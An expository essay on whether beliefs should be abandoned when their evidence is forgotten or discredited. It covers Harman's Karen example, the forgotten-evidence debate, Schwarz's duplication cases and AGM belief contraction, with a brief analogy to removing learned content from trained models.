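# Can a belief be erased once its evidence is lost? Removing beliefs from people and learned content from trained models

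## What it means to remove a belief

To believe something is to take it to be true. People form most of their beliefs from evidence, such as what they see, what others tell them and what they infer from things they already believe. They often keep a belief long after the evidence for it is gone, and epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and justification, disagree about whether they should then give it up. Logicians have devised rules for removing one belief from a larger set, and psychologists have given people false information, retracted it and measured what remained. Computer scientists now face a similar problem with machine-learning models, which keep what they learned from data after their developers delete the data.

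The philosopher Gilbert Harman gave a much-discussed example of the problem in *Change in View* (1986), a book about how people revise their beliefs through reasoning. A student called Karen learns from a report of her aptitude test that she is gifted in science and music and has little talent for history or philosophy. This fits her good grades in physics and bad grades in philosophy, but not her good grades in history and bad grades in music. Karen trusts the test and adjusts her other beliefs to match. She decides that her history course must have been easy and that she can't have worked hard enough at music. She plans to take more music and no more history. Some days later she finds out that the scores belonged to someone whose name had been confused with hers, and that her own scores are gone.

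The report no longer gives Karen any reason to believe anything about her talents, but she still believes that she has a musical gift and that the history course was easy, and she still has a plan that depends on both beliefs. Her belief about the history course doesn't refer to the test, and she could hold it for years without remembering why she formed it.

Belief can also be a matter of degree, called a credence and expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Karen, for example, might have a credence of 0.9 that she is musical. Harman preferred to treat belief as mostly all-or-nothing because, as Feldman (1989) explains in a review of the book, keeping credences up to date would require a person to have probabilities in advance for more combinations of propositions than anyone could store. On the equation Harman relied on, someone with n beliefs needs about 2^n additions to update one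 of them, which is more than a billion for thirty beliefs. Millgram (1991), in *Harman's Hardness Arguments*, replied that real beliefs are less interconnected than this assumes. His beliefs about the corner grocery, for example, bear on his beliefs about East Asian politics only through his belief that the newspaper sold there is a genuine copy of the *New York Times*. A method that exploits such gaps can often calculate the update quickly. Credences are useful here because they can represent partial removal. If Karen's credence falls from 0.9 to 0.6 when she hears of the mix-up, an all-or-nothing account has to count the belief as either kept or dropped, though she has only become less confident.

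### Two ways to lose evidence

People can lose the evidence for a belief in two ways. They can forget it, even though nothing has counted against it, or they can find it discredited, which means learning that it was false, invented or irrelevant, as Karen learned about her scores.

*Gilbert Harman Change in View* (Johnson, 1988) cites a passage in which the philosopher G. E. Moore thought that everyone knows many things for which they must once have had evidence, without knowing what that evidence was. Forgetting the evidence does less damage than it might seem to, because other facts can come to support the belief. Feldman could no longer say how he first learned that Mario Cuomo was governor of New York. But he knew that his beliefs about prominent politicians were generally right and that nobody had corrected him lately when he mentioned the governor, and these facts gave him fresh support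 for the belief. Feldman contrasts this with believing that it will be sunny next Sunday, the day of a family picnic, with no forecast to go on and no similar record of being right, so that nothing replaces the original evidence.

Discrediting a belief requires the believer to learn something new, which epistemologists call a defeater. An undercutting defeater removes the support for a belief without supporting its denial. *Measuring Change and Coherence in Evaluating Potential Change in View* (Harman, Bienkowski and colleagues, 1987) gives an example. Albert tells you that Jack is a philosopher, and you infer that he says so because he believes it and wants you to know it. Then you discover that Albert is insincere, or that he is in no position to know what Jack does. Your explanation of his remark no longer supports any conclusion about Jack, but you have learned nothing to suggest that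 Jack is *not* a philosopher. A rebutting defeater supports the denial. If Jack tells you that he is a dentist and has never studied philosophy, you have a reason to think Albert's statement is false, even if Albert is honest.

The two kinds of discovery affect credences differently. Suppose you began with a credence of 0.05 that Jack was a philosopher, and Albert's word raised it to 0.9. If you then learn that Albert's word is worthless, and nothing else has changed, your credence should return to 0.05. If Jack himself denied being a philosopher, it could fall below 0.05. Karen's discovery undercuts her belief, because the mix-up is not evidence that she is unmusical. Her real scores might have been such evidence, but nobody has them.

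A believer can also forget their evidence before it is discredited. An undercutting defeater undermines the link between the evidence and the belief, so it works only if the believer remembers that link. Suppose someone believes something about Jack because Albert told them, but has long forgotten that Albert was the source. If they now hear that Albert is a liar, they have no way to connect the news with Jack, so they keep the belief despite having the information that discredits their evidence.

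### Four things that "erased" can mean

Suppose Karen says she no longer believes that she is musical. She might now disbelieve it, with a credence close to 0, or she might have suspended judgement, with no opinion either way and an intermediate credence. *Framing the web* (Stephens, 2014) quotes the philosophers W. V. Quine and J. S. Ullian, who draw this distinction when describing how people repair an inconsistent set of beliefs. Some beliefs switch to disbelief, while others "simply give way to non-belief". Logicians who study belief change call the operation that ends in non-belief "contraction". *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1992) describes it as removing a proposition from a body of beliefs while losing as little else as possible. Contraction does not add the proposition's denial. Disbelief would be a mistake for Karen, because it would replace one unsupported opinion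 with another.

A belief can also be suppressed, so that it stays in place but stops showing. Karen sincerely tells her adviser that she has no idea whether she is musical, but she still signs up for the music course and feels that a bad mark there must be down to laziness. Stephens discusses a distinction by the philosopher Jonathan Cohen that helps explain how this can happen. For Cohen, believing something is a disposition to treat it as true, whereas accepting it is a policy of taking it as given for some purpose. A defence lawyer may accept at work that her client is innocent while believing that he is guilty. She still has that belief in court, but it doesn't affect what she argues. People can adopt or drop a policy at will, but getting rid of a belief, as Stephens puts it in setting out Cohen's view, "is not merely a choice, it requires a process". So a person who is asked to give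 up a belief can easily change only what they accept, perhaps without noticing, and a listener who has only their words to go on may not notice either.

The remaining meaning is the one that people usually have in mind when they wish they could unlearn something. It compares the person as they are with the person as they would have been:

A person has erased something they learned when their beliefs, credences, and dispositions to reason and act are what they would have been if they had never learned it.

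This is the counterfactual standard, and it requires more than disbelief, suspended judgement or suppression. Karen could suspend judgement about music and still think that her history course was easy, a belief she would never have formed without the report. Under the standard, that belief must go too. She must also regain the good opinion of her work in history that the report displaced, which simply deleting beliefs would not restore. The standard also covers how she would respond to new information. If a teacher praises her playing next month, the praise should affect her beliefs exactly as much as it would have if she had never seen the scores.

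Sometimes meeting the standard means keeping the belief with less confidence. Karen had good grades in physics before the test, so without the report she would still have thought herself good at science, with a credence of, say, 0.75. The report raised it to 0.95. To meet the standard, she has to return to 0.75. Suspending judgement about her scientific ability would remove too much. The standard requires removing only the influence of one episode of learning, which may account for a whole belief, part of one, or a small part of many.

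The standard has two difficulties. First, it relies on a comparison with a state that nobody can inspect, because it never occurred, and that becomes less definite the longer ago the learning took place. If Karen had never seen the report, she might have taken another history course and learned something quite different about herself. Second, Karen remembers the mix-up. Read literally, the standard would require her to forget both the report and the correction, so the same report could mislead her again. A more sensible version lets her remember the mix-up and requires only that the scores no longer affect what she thinks about her abilities and her courses.

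### Reasons and causes

A reason for a belief counts in favour of its truth, while a cause is what produced the belief or now sustains it. When Karen first read the report, it was both a reason for her belief and a cause of it. Once she hears of the mix-up, the report is no longer a reason, but the causes that now sustain the belief may have little to do with it. She remembers being told she was gifted, she has a coherent explanation of her old grades, and she may also enjoy thinking of herself as gifted.

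In the 1970s, Doyle built a reason maintenance system, a program that records the reasons for each stored belief and drops the belief when no valid reason is left. If Karen worked like this, news of the mix-up would remove her belief in her musical gift and, with it, her belief that her history course was easy. She would keep her belief about science because her physics grades would still support it. Doyle accepts that people do not work like this. Experiments indicate that people rarely remember the reasons for their beliefs and often keep a belief after its original basis has been destroyed. Harman interpreted this to mean that people do not keep track of which of their beliefs rest on which, so they cannot tell when new information undermines the basis of an old one.

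Conversely, a person can learn what caused a belief without losing any reason for it. If someone learns that she accepts the theory of evolution because she happened to go to a good school, that gives her no reason to doubt it. She would have more reason to doubt a belief she had picked up from a family that was regularly wrong about such things. *Rational Humility and Other Epistemic Killjoys* (2010), an MIT doctoral thesis in philosophy, looks for a principled way to tell which background influences are evidence that the believer has gone wrong.

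On one view, Karen's belief could never become too stubborn, because a mental state must respond to evidence to count as a belief. In *The Revisability View of Belief*, Helton separates this descriptive claim from the normative claim that beliefs *ought* to respond to evidence. On the descriptive claim, a conviction that did not respond to evidence in the appropriate way would be some other kind of mental state. What this implies for Karen depends heavily on what counts as appropriate. Her belief might survive the news about the scores but give way after a bad year in the music department, and most people would still call it a belief.

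### From Karen to trained models

The first question is whether a belief like Karen's should be removed at all. The answer may depend on whether its evidence was forgotten or discredited. Harman, for one, thought that a person may keep a belief until they come to think their reasons for it are no good. If the belief should go, the next question is what should remain, which in Karen's case means deciding about the history course, the physics grades and the plan to take more music.

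There are then three ways to try to remove the belief. One is to withdraw the evidence by telling Karen about the mix-up and leaving any revision to her. Another relies on a second-order judgement, which is a judgement about one's own belief. Karen concludes that she ought not to think herself musical and tries to stop for that reason. The third is causal intervention, which means acting on whatever produces or sustains the belief without offering any reason to think it true or false. For example, a drug might weaken her memory of reading the scores.

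Whichever route Karen takes, someone has to check whether it worked, and a belief that persists does not always mean the method failed. Johnson wondered how experimenters could rule out the possibility that Karen keeps her belief because she thinks the person correcting her is lying, perhaps because he fidgets. In that case she has not accepted that her evidence was bad, so in her view it was never withdrawn. Suppression causes the opposite error, because a suppressed belief seems to be gone but is still there.

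Similar questions arise for trained models. A trained model is a program that turns inputs into outputs, such as questions into answers, by calculating with many numbers called weights. During training, a procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of example data. The finished model does not use the training file when it runs, so deleting the file changes neither the weights nor the answers, much as shredding the report would not change Karen's beliefs. To remove the content, developers have to alter the weights or train again without the file. Training again would also produce an actual example of the state that the counterfactual standard describes, which nobody can have in Karen's case.

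## Whether a belief should go when its evidence is lost

The philosopher Alvin Goldman raised the problem of forgotten evidence in 1979 and gave this example of it in 1999. Last year Sally read in the science section of the *New York Times* that broccoli is healthy, and she believed it. She still does, though she has forgotten where she learned it and has since met nothing that confirms or undermines it. Goldman thought that Sally's belief is still justified and that, if it is true, she knows it. But if she had read it in the *National Enquirer*, an American tabloid, and forgotten that, he thought her belief would not be justified, because her only source for it was a bad one.

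Sakuragi (2024), in *Successfully remembering a belief and the problem of forgotten evidence*, explains why this pair of cases is a problem for any theory on which justification depends only on the believer's present state of mind, including evidentialism, the view that beliefs should always match the evidence one has now. The two women, Times Sally and Enquirer Sally, have the same belief, the same sense of remembering it and the same general trust in their memories. To agree with Goldman about both of them, an evidentialist must find a justifier in Times Sally's mind today that Enquirer Sally lacks. The justifier must also be common, because people have forgotten the sources of much of what they know, and if only a few people had it, most remembered knowledge would turn out to be unjustified. But Enquirer Sally also has any justifier that almost everyone has, such as the feeling of remembering.

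### Answers to the forgotten-evidence cases

The evidentialists Earl Conee and Richard Feldman answered that Times Sally still has evidence for her belief. She recalls with some vividness and confidence that broccoli is healthy, and since this is common knowledge, she has probably picked up new evidence for it. Dogramaci's *Forget and Forgive* describes a related suggestion, that since Sally believes most of her beliefs have turned out to be accurate, the mere fact that she has this one is some evidence that it is true.

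Suppose that about 80 per cent of what Sally remembers about food is true, and that she has no other evidence about broccoli. Her credence should then be about 0.8, whichever paper she read. If the *Times* article originally supported a credence of 0.9 and the *Enquirer* article only 0.6, then forgetting the source should make Times Sally a little less confident, and it entitles Enquirer Sally to more confidence than her article originally justified. The philosopher Michael Huemer found it hard to accept that time and forgetting could turn an unjustified belief into a justified one, and Goldman agreed with him. An evidentialist can reply that Enquirer Sally has also forgotten the one fact that made her belief look weak, so her evidence no longer gives her a reason to trust it less than her other beliefs about food.

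Dogramaci worries instead that the argument is circular, because any reason Sally has for thinking that her past beliefs were mostly accurate must itself rest on things she remembers. Dogramaci allows that trust in one's memory may be justified by default, without any supporting reasons. But if some beliefs can be justified that way, it is less clear why the belief about broccoli should need evidence.

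Tyler Burge gave up the assumption that only the present counts. He was considering long arguments, in which a person accepts a premise early and relies on it much later, when she no longer has the reasons for it in mind. If she needed fresh reasons each time she used the premise, she could hardly ever reach a conclusion. Burge concluded that memory preserves a belief's rational standing along with the belief, and he later extended this to beliefs that a person keeps without using them in an argument. McGrath (2007), in *Memory and epistemic conservatism*, calls this position preservationism and defines it as the view that a remembered belief is rational if the person acquired it rationally and irrational if she did not, unless she has since gained a special reason to drop it or to hold it. Preservationism gives the same verdict as Goldman on each Sally.

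McGrath rejects the part about irrational beliefs. Suppose your six-year-old son once told you, falsely, that Hannibal fought in the third Punic War, and you believed him despite having good reason to doubt him. Years later you have forgotten the conversation but still hold the belief, along with the beliefs that there were three Punic Wars and that Rome fought Carthage in them. A preservationist has to conclude that it would be rational to drop the belief about Hannibal and keep the others. But you can see no relevant difference between them, and if by luck you dropped only your badly formed beliefs, you couldn't defend your choice. McGrath thinks keeping the belief is what makes sense given everything you now have to work with, so it concedes too little to call you merely blameless, like someone who commits the gambler's fallacy without knowing that it is a fallacy.

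Goldman and McGrath are partly answering different questions. Goldman asks whether Sally's belief is justified in the sense that knowledge requires. McGrath agrees that the Hannibal belief is not knowledge, but asks what you should do with it now. McGrath's question matters more for deciding whether someone should give up a belief, because nobody can follow an instruction to drop beliefs they formed badly and no longer remember forming.

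McGrath himself defends a kind of conservatism, the view that one may keep a belief unless there is a special reason to give it up. Having kept a belief itself counts in favour of keeping it, so both Sallys may keep theirs without first establishing that their memories are reliable. He defends this only as a principle about memory, and he thinks it needs qualifications that make it less powerful against scepticism than some philosophers had hoped.

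A conservative has to accept that forgetting bad reasoning can sometimes make the resulting belief rational. In Dogramaci's example, a coffee addict called Joe convinces himself by wishful thinking that coffee is healthy. He knows at the time what he is doing, but later forgets how he came to believe it. If the belief is now rational, Joe has laundered it. If it is irrational, he is in a rut, since he has no reason to change his mind and no better-founded opinion to adopt instead. New evidence would help only partly. Suppose wishful thinking gave him a credence of 0.9 where 0.5 would have been reasonable, and he then reads a study whose result is four times as likely if coffee is *not* healthy. His credence should fall to about 0.69. Without the wishful thinking, it would have fallen to 0.2.

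Philosophers disagree about whether the belief is rational in cases like Joe's. Burge, Goldman and Huemer count it as irrational, even though Goldman thinks that justification can depend on facts outside the believer's mind and Huemer does not. Harman, McGrath, and Conee and Feldman count it as rational. Dogramaci observes that many of the writers on both sides rely only on a strong intuition.

Dogramaci sides with those who forgive Joe. He argues that people call one another's beliefs irrational to get them to form beliefs more reliably, which makes it safer for everyone to rely on what others tell them. While Joe does not remember the wishful thinking, he cannot connect the criticism with anything he did. If someone told him about it, he would know that the belief was unreliable, and calling it irrational as well would achieve nothing. If he still kept the belief, he would deserve criticism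 for a new mistake, ignoring what he had just learned. Other people who know the story would learn more from criticism of the original wishful thinking. Dogramaci concludes that Joe's belief is rational, although Joe does not know that coffee is healthy and nobody should take his word for it.

The step from "this criticism would be useless" to "this criticism would be false" is doubtful. Dogramaci admits that the argument is neither deductively valid nor inductively strong, but defends the step by suggesting that people probably adopted a concept of rationality whose correct use serves its purpose. This won't persuade anyone who thinks a criticism can be both true and pointless. Still, the argument sensibly limits Joe's forgiveness to the time before he accepts the news about his wishful thinking. After that, his evidence is discredited as well as forgotten.

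Sakuragi tries to defend theories like evidentialism without treating Enquirer Sally's belief as justified, by denying that the two Sallys are really alike. On his account, a belief lasts because other things the person knows, and is disposed to notice or recall, support it, not simply because it was stored. If an eight-digit number keeps occurring to you and you can't connect it with anything, you will eventually stop treating it as a memory, even if it is an old friend's telephone number. Times Sally was a good enough judge of sources to trust a reliable one, and she probably still is, so she has had many chances to find and recognise new evidence about broccoli. Enquirer Sally had less to support her belief and is more likely to lose it altogether. If she keeps it, that is probably because she still trusts papers like the *Enquirer*, where she will find more bad evidence.

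Sakuragi accepts that this reply works only for typical cases. If Times Sally had lost everything except the feeling of remembering, her belief would be unjustified. If Enquirer Sally had become a better judge of sources and now held her belief on that basis, it would be justified. The reply also depends on how forgetting works. A reviewer of his article suggested that badly founded beliefs might also be preserved by the illusory truth effect, the tendency to find a statement more believable after meeting it repeatedly. Sakuragi answers that beliefs sustained this way are unjustified anyway. He also objects to Conee and Feldman that being able to get evidence is not the same as having it, yet part of what he credits Times Sally with is an ability to get evidence.

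### Discredited evidence and Harman's two principles

Someone who has only forgotten her evidence has learned nothing against her belief. This fact is central to Harman's account of when to stop believing. He accepted the positive undermining principle, which says that a person should give up a belief when she positively believes that her reasons for it are no good. He rejected the negative undermining principle, which says that she should give up a belief whenever she does not associate it with an adequate justification. As Feldman (1989) reports the argument, the negative principle would implausibly require people to abandon most of their beliefs, because they generally can't remember their justifications.

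Harman also thought that people should not *try* to remember their justifications. Memory is limited, and a full record would include, in a phrase that Millgram quotes, "an incredible number of mostly perceptual original premises", along with the steps from them to each conclusion. Harman held that people should not fill their minds with trivial matters (his rule of clutter avoidance) or give up a belief that they could immediately and rationally reinstate (his Get Back Principle). If Feldman had dropped his belief that Cuomo was governor, he would have reached it again at once from other things he knew.

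Millgram replies that keeping track of reasons is hard only in practice, because human memory is limited, and that it is easy to program a computer to do it. Harman's alternative was a coherence theory, on which people revise their beliefs according to how well those beliefs fit together. Millgram argues that checking this fit across a large set of beliefs is probably hard in principle, so a bigger and faster computer would not help. Harman's method may therefore be harder than keeping track of reasons, which he rejected as too hard.

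A simpler objection is that the negative principle requires people to give up so many beliefs only if "justification" means the original justification. As Feldman's belief about the governor showed, a person can gain a new one, and evidentialists require only that a belief be justified now. On that reading, the principle rules out only beliefs like Feldman's hunch that the picnic would be sunny. Doyle also suggests that the absence of any past sign that a belief is false can itself count as a reason for keeping it. People who insist on reasons could then keep nearly everything Harman wanted them to keep.

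In debriefing experiments, researchers give people false evidence and later tell them that it was false, yet many go on believing what it suggested. Godden (2012), in *Rethinking the debriefing paradigm*, argues that this is irrational even on Harman's coherence theory, which lets people keep beliefs whose justification they no longer have. He classes such cases as positive undermining, so the verdict doesn't depend on the negative principle. Under that principle, participants with nothing else to go on would also have had to give up the belief, since they have no adequate justification left.

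The positive principle applies to a particular person only if she thinks that the discredited evidence was her reason for the belief, so applying it requires knowing what she thinks her reasons are. Straight after the correction, she will almost certainly see that the evidence was her reason. But in the meantime she may have thought of other explanations for her supposed talent and now count those among her reasons. She may then accept that the scores were false and still sincerely think that her belief has enough support without them. In that case, the positive principle would apply only if she realised that those other reasons were no good either.

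### Keeping a belief that the evidence no longer supports

In most ordinary cases, evidentialists and conservatives disagree less about which beliefs a person may keep after forgetting the evidence than about why she may keep them. Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, looks for cases in which they must give different advice. He begins with a case he calls Evidence Lost: a renowned biologist tells you that frogs have three livers, and years later you still believe this but have forgotten how you came to. It seems rational to go on believing it. Schwarz does not think this refutes evidentialism, for a reason he takes from Kevin McCain. If you generally form beliefs about animal anatomy from relevant evidence, then your belief about frogs is a sign that you once had evidence for it, and that sign is itself evidence that frogs have three livers.

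To block this reply, Schwarz needs a case in which a belief's survival indicates nothing about its truth. In his example, Vat, you build an exact duplicate of your own brain in a vat. When you begin on Monday, you have no serious doubt that you are an ordinary person with a body. On Friday you switch the duplicate on. It has the same experiences as you, seems to remember the same life, and is just as confident that it is an ordinary person, so this confidence is no longer a sign of being right.

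Three assumptions determine what your evidence supports on Friday. First, the world very probably contains two such brains, one in a body and one in a vat, and you have one of them. Second, if two subjects in the same world are alike on the inside, any evidence that fits your being one of them also fits your being the other. Third, evidence that fits both makes them equally probable. Together these put the probability that you are the ordinary person at about 1/2. An evidentialist should therefore advise you to go from near-certainty on Monday to complete indecision on Friday, even if nothing unexpected happened in between.

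Schwarz thinks that you should remain confident, and his opening argument rests on a principle about news. If you reasonably judged in advance that a piece of information had no bearing on a belief, then receiving it should not change the belief. Let A be a claim that is certain not to change from true to false or back, and let E be what you are about to learn. Then:

If supposing that you are about to learn E does not change your credence in A, then learning E should not change it either.

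On Monday you knew that you would switch the duplicate on, and knowing this didn't make you doubt that you were an ordinary person. So actually switching it on shouldn't make you doubt it either. Schwarz also calls this principle conservatism, but notes that it is only loosely related to Harman's. Harman's principle lets people keep beliefs that nothing special counts against, whereas Schwarz's constrains how credences may respond to new information.

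He also argues from accuracy. If you become unsure whether you are the duplicate, you also become unsure whether you were ever a child, where you were born and whether you went to school. You could have foreseen on Monday that this would make your beliefs less accurate. A common measure of error is the square of the distance between a credence and the truth. By that measure, the error on each true belief about your past rises from 0.0001 to 0.25 as your credence drops from 0.99 to 0.5. It would be strange if rationality required a change that you knew would make you less accurate, when you could keep your beliefs as they were.

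The same change can also cost you money. In this version of Schwarz's case, you duplicate your whole body and its surroundings, so that the duplicate can trade as well. On Monday a bookmaker offers you, for $0.90, a ticket that pays $1 if you once went to school. You are almost certain that you did, so the ticket is worth nearly $1 to you and you buy it. By Saturday, having followed your evidence, you are only 50 per cent confident, so the ticket is worth about $0.50 to you. The bookmaker offers $0.60 for it and you sell. You have lost $0.30, although each trade looked profitable when you made it and the bookmaker knew nothing that you didn't. If you had kept your Monday belief, you would have kept the ticket and gained $0.10. Schwarz argues that an ideally rational person who cared only about money would not knowingly incur an avoidable loss. Nothing is wrong with your goals or with how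 you acted on your beliefs, so he concludes that the beliefs themselves are at fault.

His remaining argument concerns self-deception. Suppose you find a lump in your neck that could be thyroid cancer or a harmless cyst. You arrange for someone to make 100 copies of you, identical to you except that their lumps are all cysts. If you then treat each of the 101 people as equally likely to be you, your credence that your lump is harmless should be at least 100/101, or about 0.99. Making the copies would have made you confident of good news without affecting your health. Evidentialism would therefore allow you to bring about the belief you wish for, although evidentialists usually see their view as a protection against wishful thinking.

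### What evidentialists can answer

One reply is that your evidence on Friday is not neutral. Timothy Williamson, for example, holds that an ordinary person's evidence rules out being a brain in a vat, even if a brain in a vat could not tell the difference. Schwarz responds with a case in which a machine copies your entire kitchen, with you sitting at the table, so there is no vat to rule out. An evidentialist can then reply that genuine memories are evidence, and that only you have genuine memories of school, since your copy merely seems to remember it. Schwarz considers this position tenable but thinks it causes problems elsewhere.

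He tests it with a case called Three Chests. A treasure is in a red, a green or a blue chest, and you give each a probability of 1/3. You will look into the red chest on Monday and the green one on Tuesday. If you see the treasure, the experimenter will put you that night into the state you would have been in had the chest been empty. If the treasure is in the blue chest, you end up with genuine memories of two empty chests, and your credence in blue should be close to 1. If it is in the red or the green chest, you have a genuine memory of only one empty chest, and your credence in blue should be 1/2. So wherever the treasure is, your credence in blue is bound to rise from 1/3, and on average it will be about 2/3.

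Schwarz himself discusses a weakness in Three Chests. Because of the erasure, your later beliefs don't depend on what you saw, so nobody could be built to follow his own principle reliably in this case either. He therefore adds a case in which nobody loses any evidence. A coin with a 99 per cent chance of landing heads is tossed while you and your friend Pedro are asleep. On heads, you go into one of 100 rooms, and a machine splits Pedro into 99 people who fill the rest. On tails, the machine splits you instead, and Pedro stays single. You wake up and notice that you are not Pedro. If each room is equally likely to be yours, the probability of not being Pedro was 0.01 given heads and 0.99 given tails. Since 0.99 × 0.01 equals 0.01 × 0.99, your evidence now makes heads and tails equally likely. Yet you were 99 per cent confident of heads before you fell asleep, and you have learned nothing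 that you would then have counted as news about the coin. Schwarz thinks you should still be 99 per cent confident. He allows that one could avoid the conflict by not treating all the rooms alike and giving the products of splitting a lower probability, but he sees no motive for doing so.

Evidentialists can also accept that your evidence in Vat is neutral and blame the consequences on bad luck. On this view, people who lose information become less accurate and may lose money as a result, but they have not been unreasonable. Schwarz replies that nothing in Vat forces you to lose information. You could keep believing what you believed on Monday, and you stop only because you insist on matching your belief to your evidence.

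A more radical defence is that past beliefs have no authority over present ones. Brian Hedden holds that being rational means believing and acting sensibly given one's present mental state. If you know what you believed on Monday and what two equally capable people believed, it is not obvious why your own old opinion should get special treatment. Schwarz answers that rules for changing beliefs apply to a process that runs from one time to another, and do not tell you to look up your old opinion and adopt it. If you watch someone put two apples into an empty box and take one out, you should think that one apple is left, but only because you ought to have kept the information that there were two. A defender of Hedden's view could reply that what you should think depends on whether you remember the two apples, and that forgetting them would not be irrational.

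This disagreement may come down to whether rationality is a standard for a person at a moment or for a person over time. Schwarz thinks an ideally rational agent never forgets, but he accepts that people with limited memories can rationally store only what they are likely to need. He also grants that his cases are far-fetched and that evidentialism may give sensible results in ordinary life. His cases count against the claim that a belief must *always* go when the evidence stops supporting it, but they do little to help someone whose evidence has been discredited, as Karen's case shows.

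### What the views imply for Karen

All these views imply that Karen should give up her belief that she is musical when she learns that the aptitude scores were not hers. For an evidentialist, her remaining evidence is mainly her bad grades in music. For Burge, she had good reason to trust the report when she read it, but she now has a special reason to stop. Harman's positive principle applies because she knows that the scores were her reason, and Dogramaci's forgiveness would end once she accepted the news. Schwarz's principle does not protect the belief either, because the news was relevant by her own earlier standards. If someone had asked her, on the day she read the report, how confident she would be if the scores turned out to be another student's, she would have given a much lower figure.

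Suppose that Karen forgets the report and later hears that the testing office had mixed up some names. She has no idea that this concerns her. Harman would let her keep the belief, because she does not think her reasons for it are bad. McGrath also holds that if a person has forgotten her original evidence for a belief, strong evidence against that evidence need not make it rational for her to give up the belief. An evidentialist would instead have Karen weigh how often her remembered opinions of her own talents have proved right against her music grades, which might leave her with little confidence. Sakuragi would ask whether she is still a good judge of such things.

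The views differ more over her belief that the history course was easy, which rested on the report only indirectly. An evidentialist thinks she should give it up as soon as her evidence no longer supports it, whether or not she notices. On the positive principle, she may keep it until she realises that the report was her only reason for it. The same is true of her belief that she did not work hard enough at music. If she gives up her belief in her talent but keeps the one about her laziness, she can still explain away her bad grades and may soon believe she is musical again. Under the Get Back Principle, she would then have to give up both beliefs or have no reason to give up her belief in her talent.

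## Working out what should remain after evidence is withdrawn

Once Karen gives up her belief that she is musical, she still has to decide what to think about the history course, her supposed laziness and the plan to take more music. Logicians treat this as calculating what a person should believe after removing one belief, given everything she believed before. Most work on the problem starts from the AGM model, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985.

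### Contraction and recovery

The AGM model represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences, K, that includes everything its members logically imply. Nobody believes everything their beliefs imply, so the philosopher Isaac Levi interpreted K as what the person is *committed* to believing, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006). Contracting K by a sentence p gives a smaller set, written K÷p, that does not imply p.

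It is not enough to delete p, because other beliefs may imply it. Suppose Karen believes that she is musical and that, if she is musical, her bad grades in music came from laziness. If she deletes only the conclusion about laziness, the other two beliefs bring it straight back, so one of them has to go too. Logic alone doesn't settle which. The AGM method considers all the largest subsets of K that do not imply p. A selection function picks the best of these, and K÷p keeps whatever the chosen subsets have in common. Every contraction of this kind satisfies six postulates, and any operation that satisfies all six is a contraction of this kind. Two of them matter most here:

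- **Success:** unless p is a logical truth, K÷p does not imply p.
- **Recovery:** adding p back to K÷p restores every belief in K. In symbols, K ⊆ (K÷p)+p, where + adds a sentence and everything that then follows.

Recovery is meant to prevent the unnecessary loss of beliefs, and it often gives the right result. For example, someone who stops believing she has a dollar in her pocket and then finds the dollar seems to end up with the same beliefs she had before.

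The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's Cleopatra example shows how Recovery can bring back beliefs whose source has been discredited. You read in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, and you believe both. A knowledgeable friend then tells you that the book is a historical novel, so you stop believing that Cleopatra had a child. Later, you learn from a reliable source that she did have a child. You should now believe that, but have no opinion about whether she had a son or a daughter. Recovery requires you to believe again that she had both, although the novel is your only evidence for either.

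This happens because K must include every consequence of its members, so if K contains q, it also contains "if p, then q" for any p. Removing p never requires removing this conditional, because adding "if p, then q" to a set that does not imply p will not make the set imply p. So you keep the conditional "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son", and as soon as you hear that she had a child, you conclude again that she had a son. By the counterfactual standard, you have not erased what you learned from the novel, because someone who had never opened it would have heard about the child and drawn no conclusion about its sex.

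Logicians have found it hard to drop Recovery while keeping the rest of the model. Hans Rott and Maurice Pagnucco studied severe withdrawal, an alternative that does not satisfy Recovery but links unrelated beliefs. A scholar may believe that her car is in front of the house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*. She ought to be able to give up either belief and keep the other, but under severe withdrawal at least one of these changes is impossible. According to the encyclopedia, finding a plausible contraction without Recovery is still an open problem for sets of beliefs that include all their logical consequences.

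### Basic and derived beliefs

A more successful approach uses a belief base, which lists only the beliefs that a person holds independently of others. Her other beliefs are derived from the base, and she automatically loses each one when the base no longer implies it. If her base contains "Cleopatra had a son" and "Cleopatra had a daughter", she has to delete both to stop believing that Cleopatra had a child. If she later adds "Cleopatra had a child" to the base, neither of the deleted beliefs comes back.

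Two people can hold the same beliefs on different bases, and the difference shows only when they have to give a belief up. In the encyclopedia's example, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds both as basic beliefs. Bob's basic beliefs are that the party will support the subsidy and that Smith will vote for it if and only if the party supports it. When both learn that the party will oppose the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob now expects her not to.

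Karen's belief about the history course could be like Abe's belief about Smith or like Bob's. If her base contains "I have little talent for history" and "if I have little talent for history, a course in which I got good grades must have been easy", she will lose the belief about the course along with the belief about her talent. But if she simply stored "that course was easy" as a fact, nothing in her base connects it with the report, and it will stay.

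A base also doesn't record where the basic beliefs came from. Suppose you also learned from the Cleopatra novel that she spoke nine languages. When you stop believing that she had a child, contraction leaves your belief about the languages in place, because it has nothing to do with whether she had a child. Contraction only removes a given sentence, so after your friend discredits the novel, someone still has to work out which sentences came from it.

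### Entrenchment

Within the AGM model, Gärdenfors proposed to settle what goes by ranking sentences according to their epistemic entrenchment, which is roughly how useful they are in inquiry and deliberation. A law of nature is normally more entrenched than a single observation, because it explains more. When two beliefs can't both stay, the less entrenched one goes. The exact rule is that an old belief q survives the removal of p if "p or q" is more entrenched than p. (Logical truths are an exception, since nobody can remove them.)

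Doyle reports an example that Gärdenfors used to explain this. You believe that it is raining, that if it rains Oscar wears his hat, and therefore that Oscar is wearing his hat. Then you give up the belief about the rain. Whether you should still believe in the hat depends on which of these is more entrenched:

- Either it is raining or Oscar is wearing his hat. (If it isn't raining, he wears it anyway.)
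- Either it is raining or Oscar is not wearing his hat. (If it isn't raining, he leaves it at home.)

If you believe that it is raining and that Oscar is wearing a hat, you are committed to both "it is raining or Oscar is wearing a hat" and "it is raining or Oscar is not wearing a hat", because each follows from "it is raining". Together they also imply that it is raining, so to stop believing in the rain you have to give up at least one. If the first is more entrenched, you keep it and still believe that Oscar is wearing a hat. If rain is Oscar's only reason for wearing a hat, the second should be more entrenched, and you give up your belief about the hat along with your belief about the rain.

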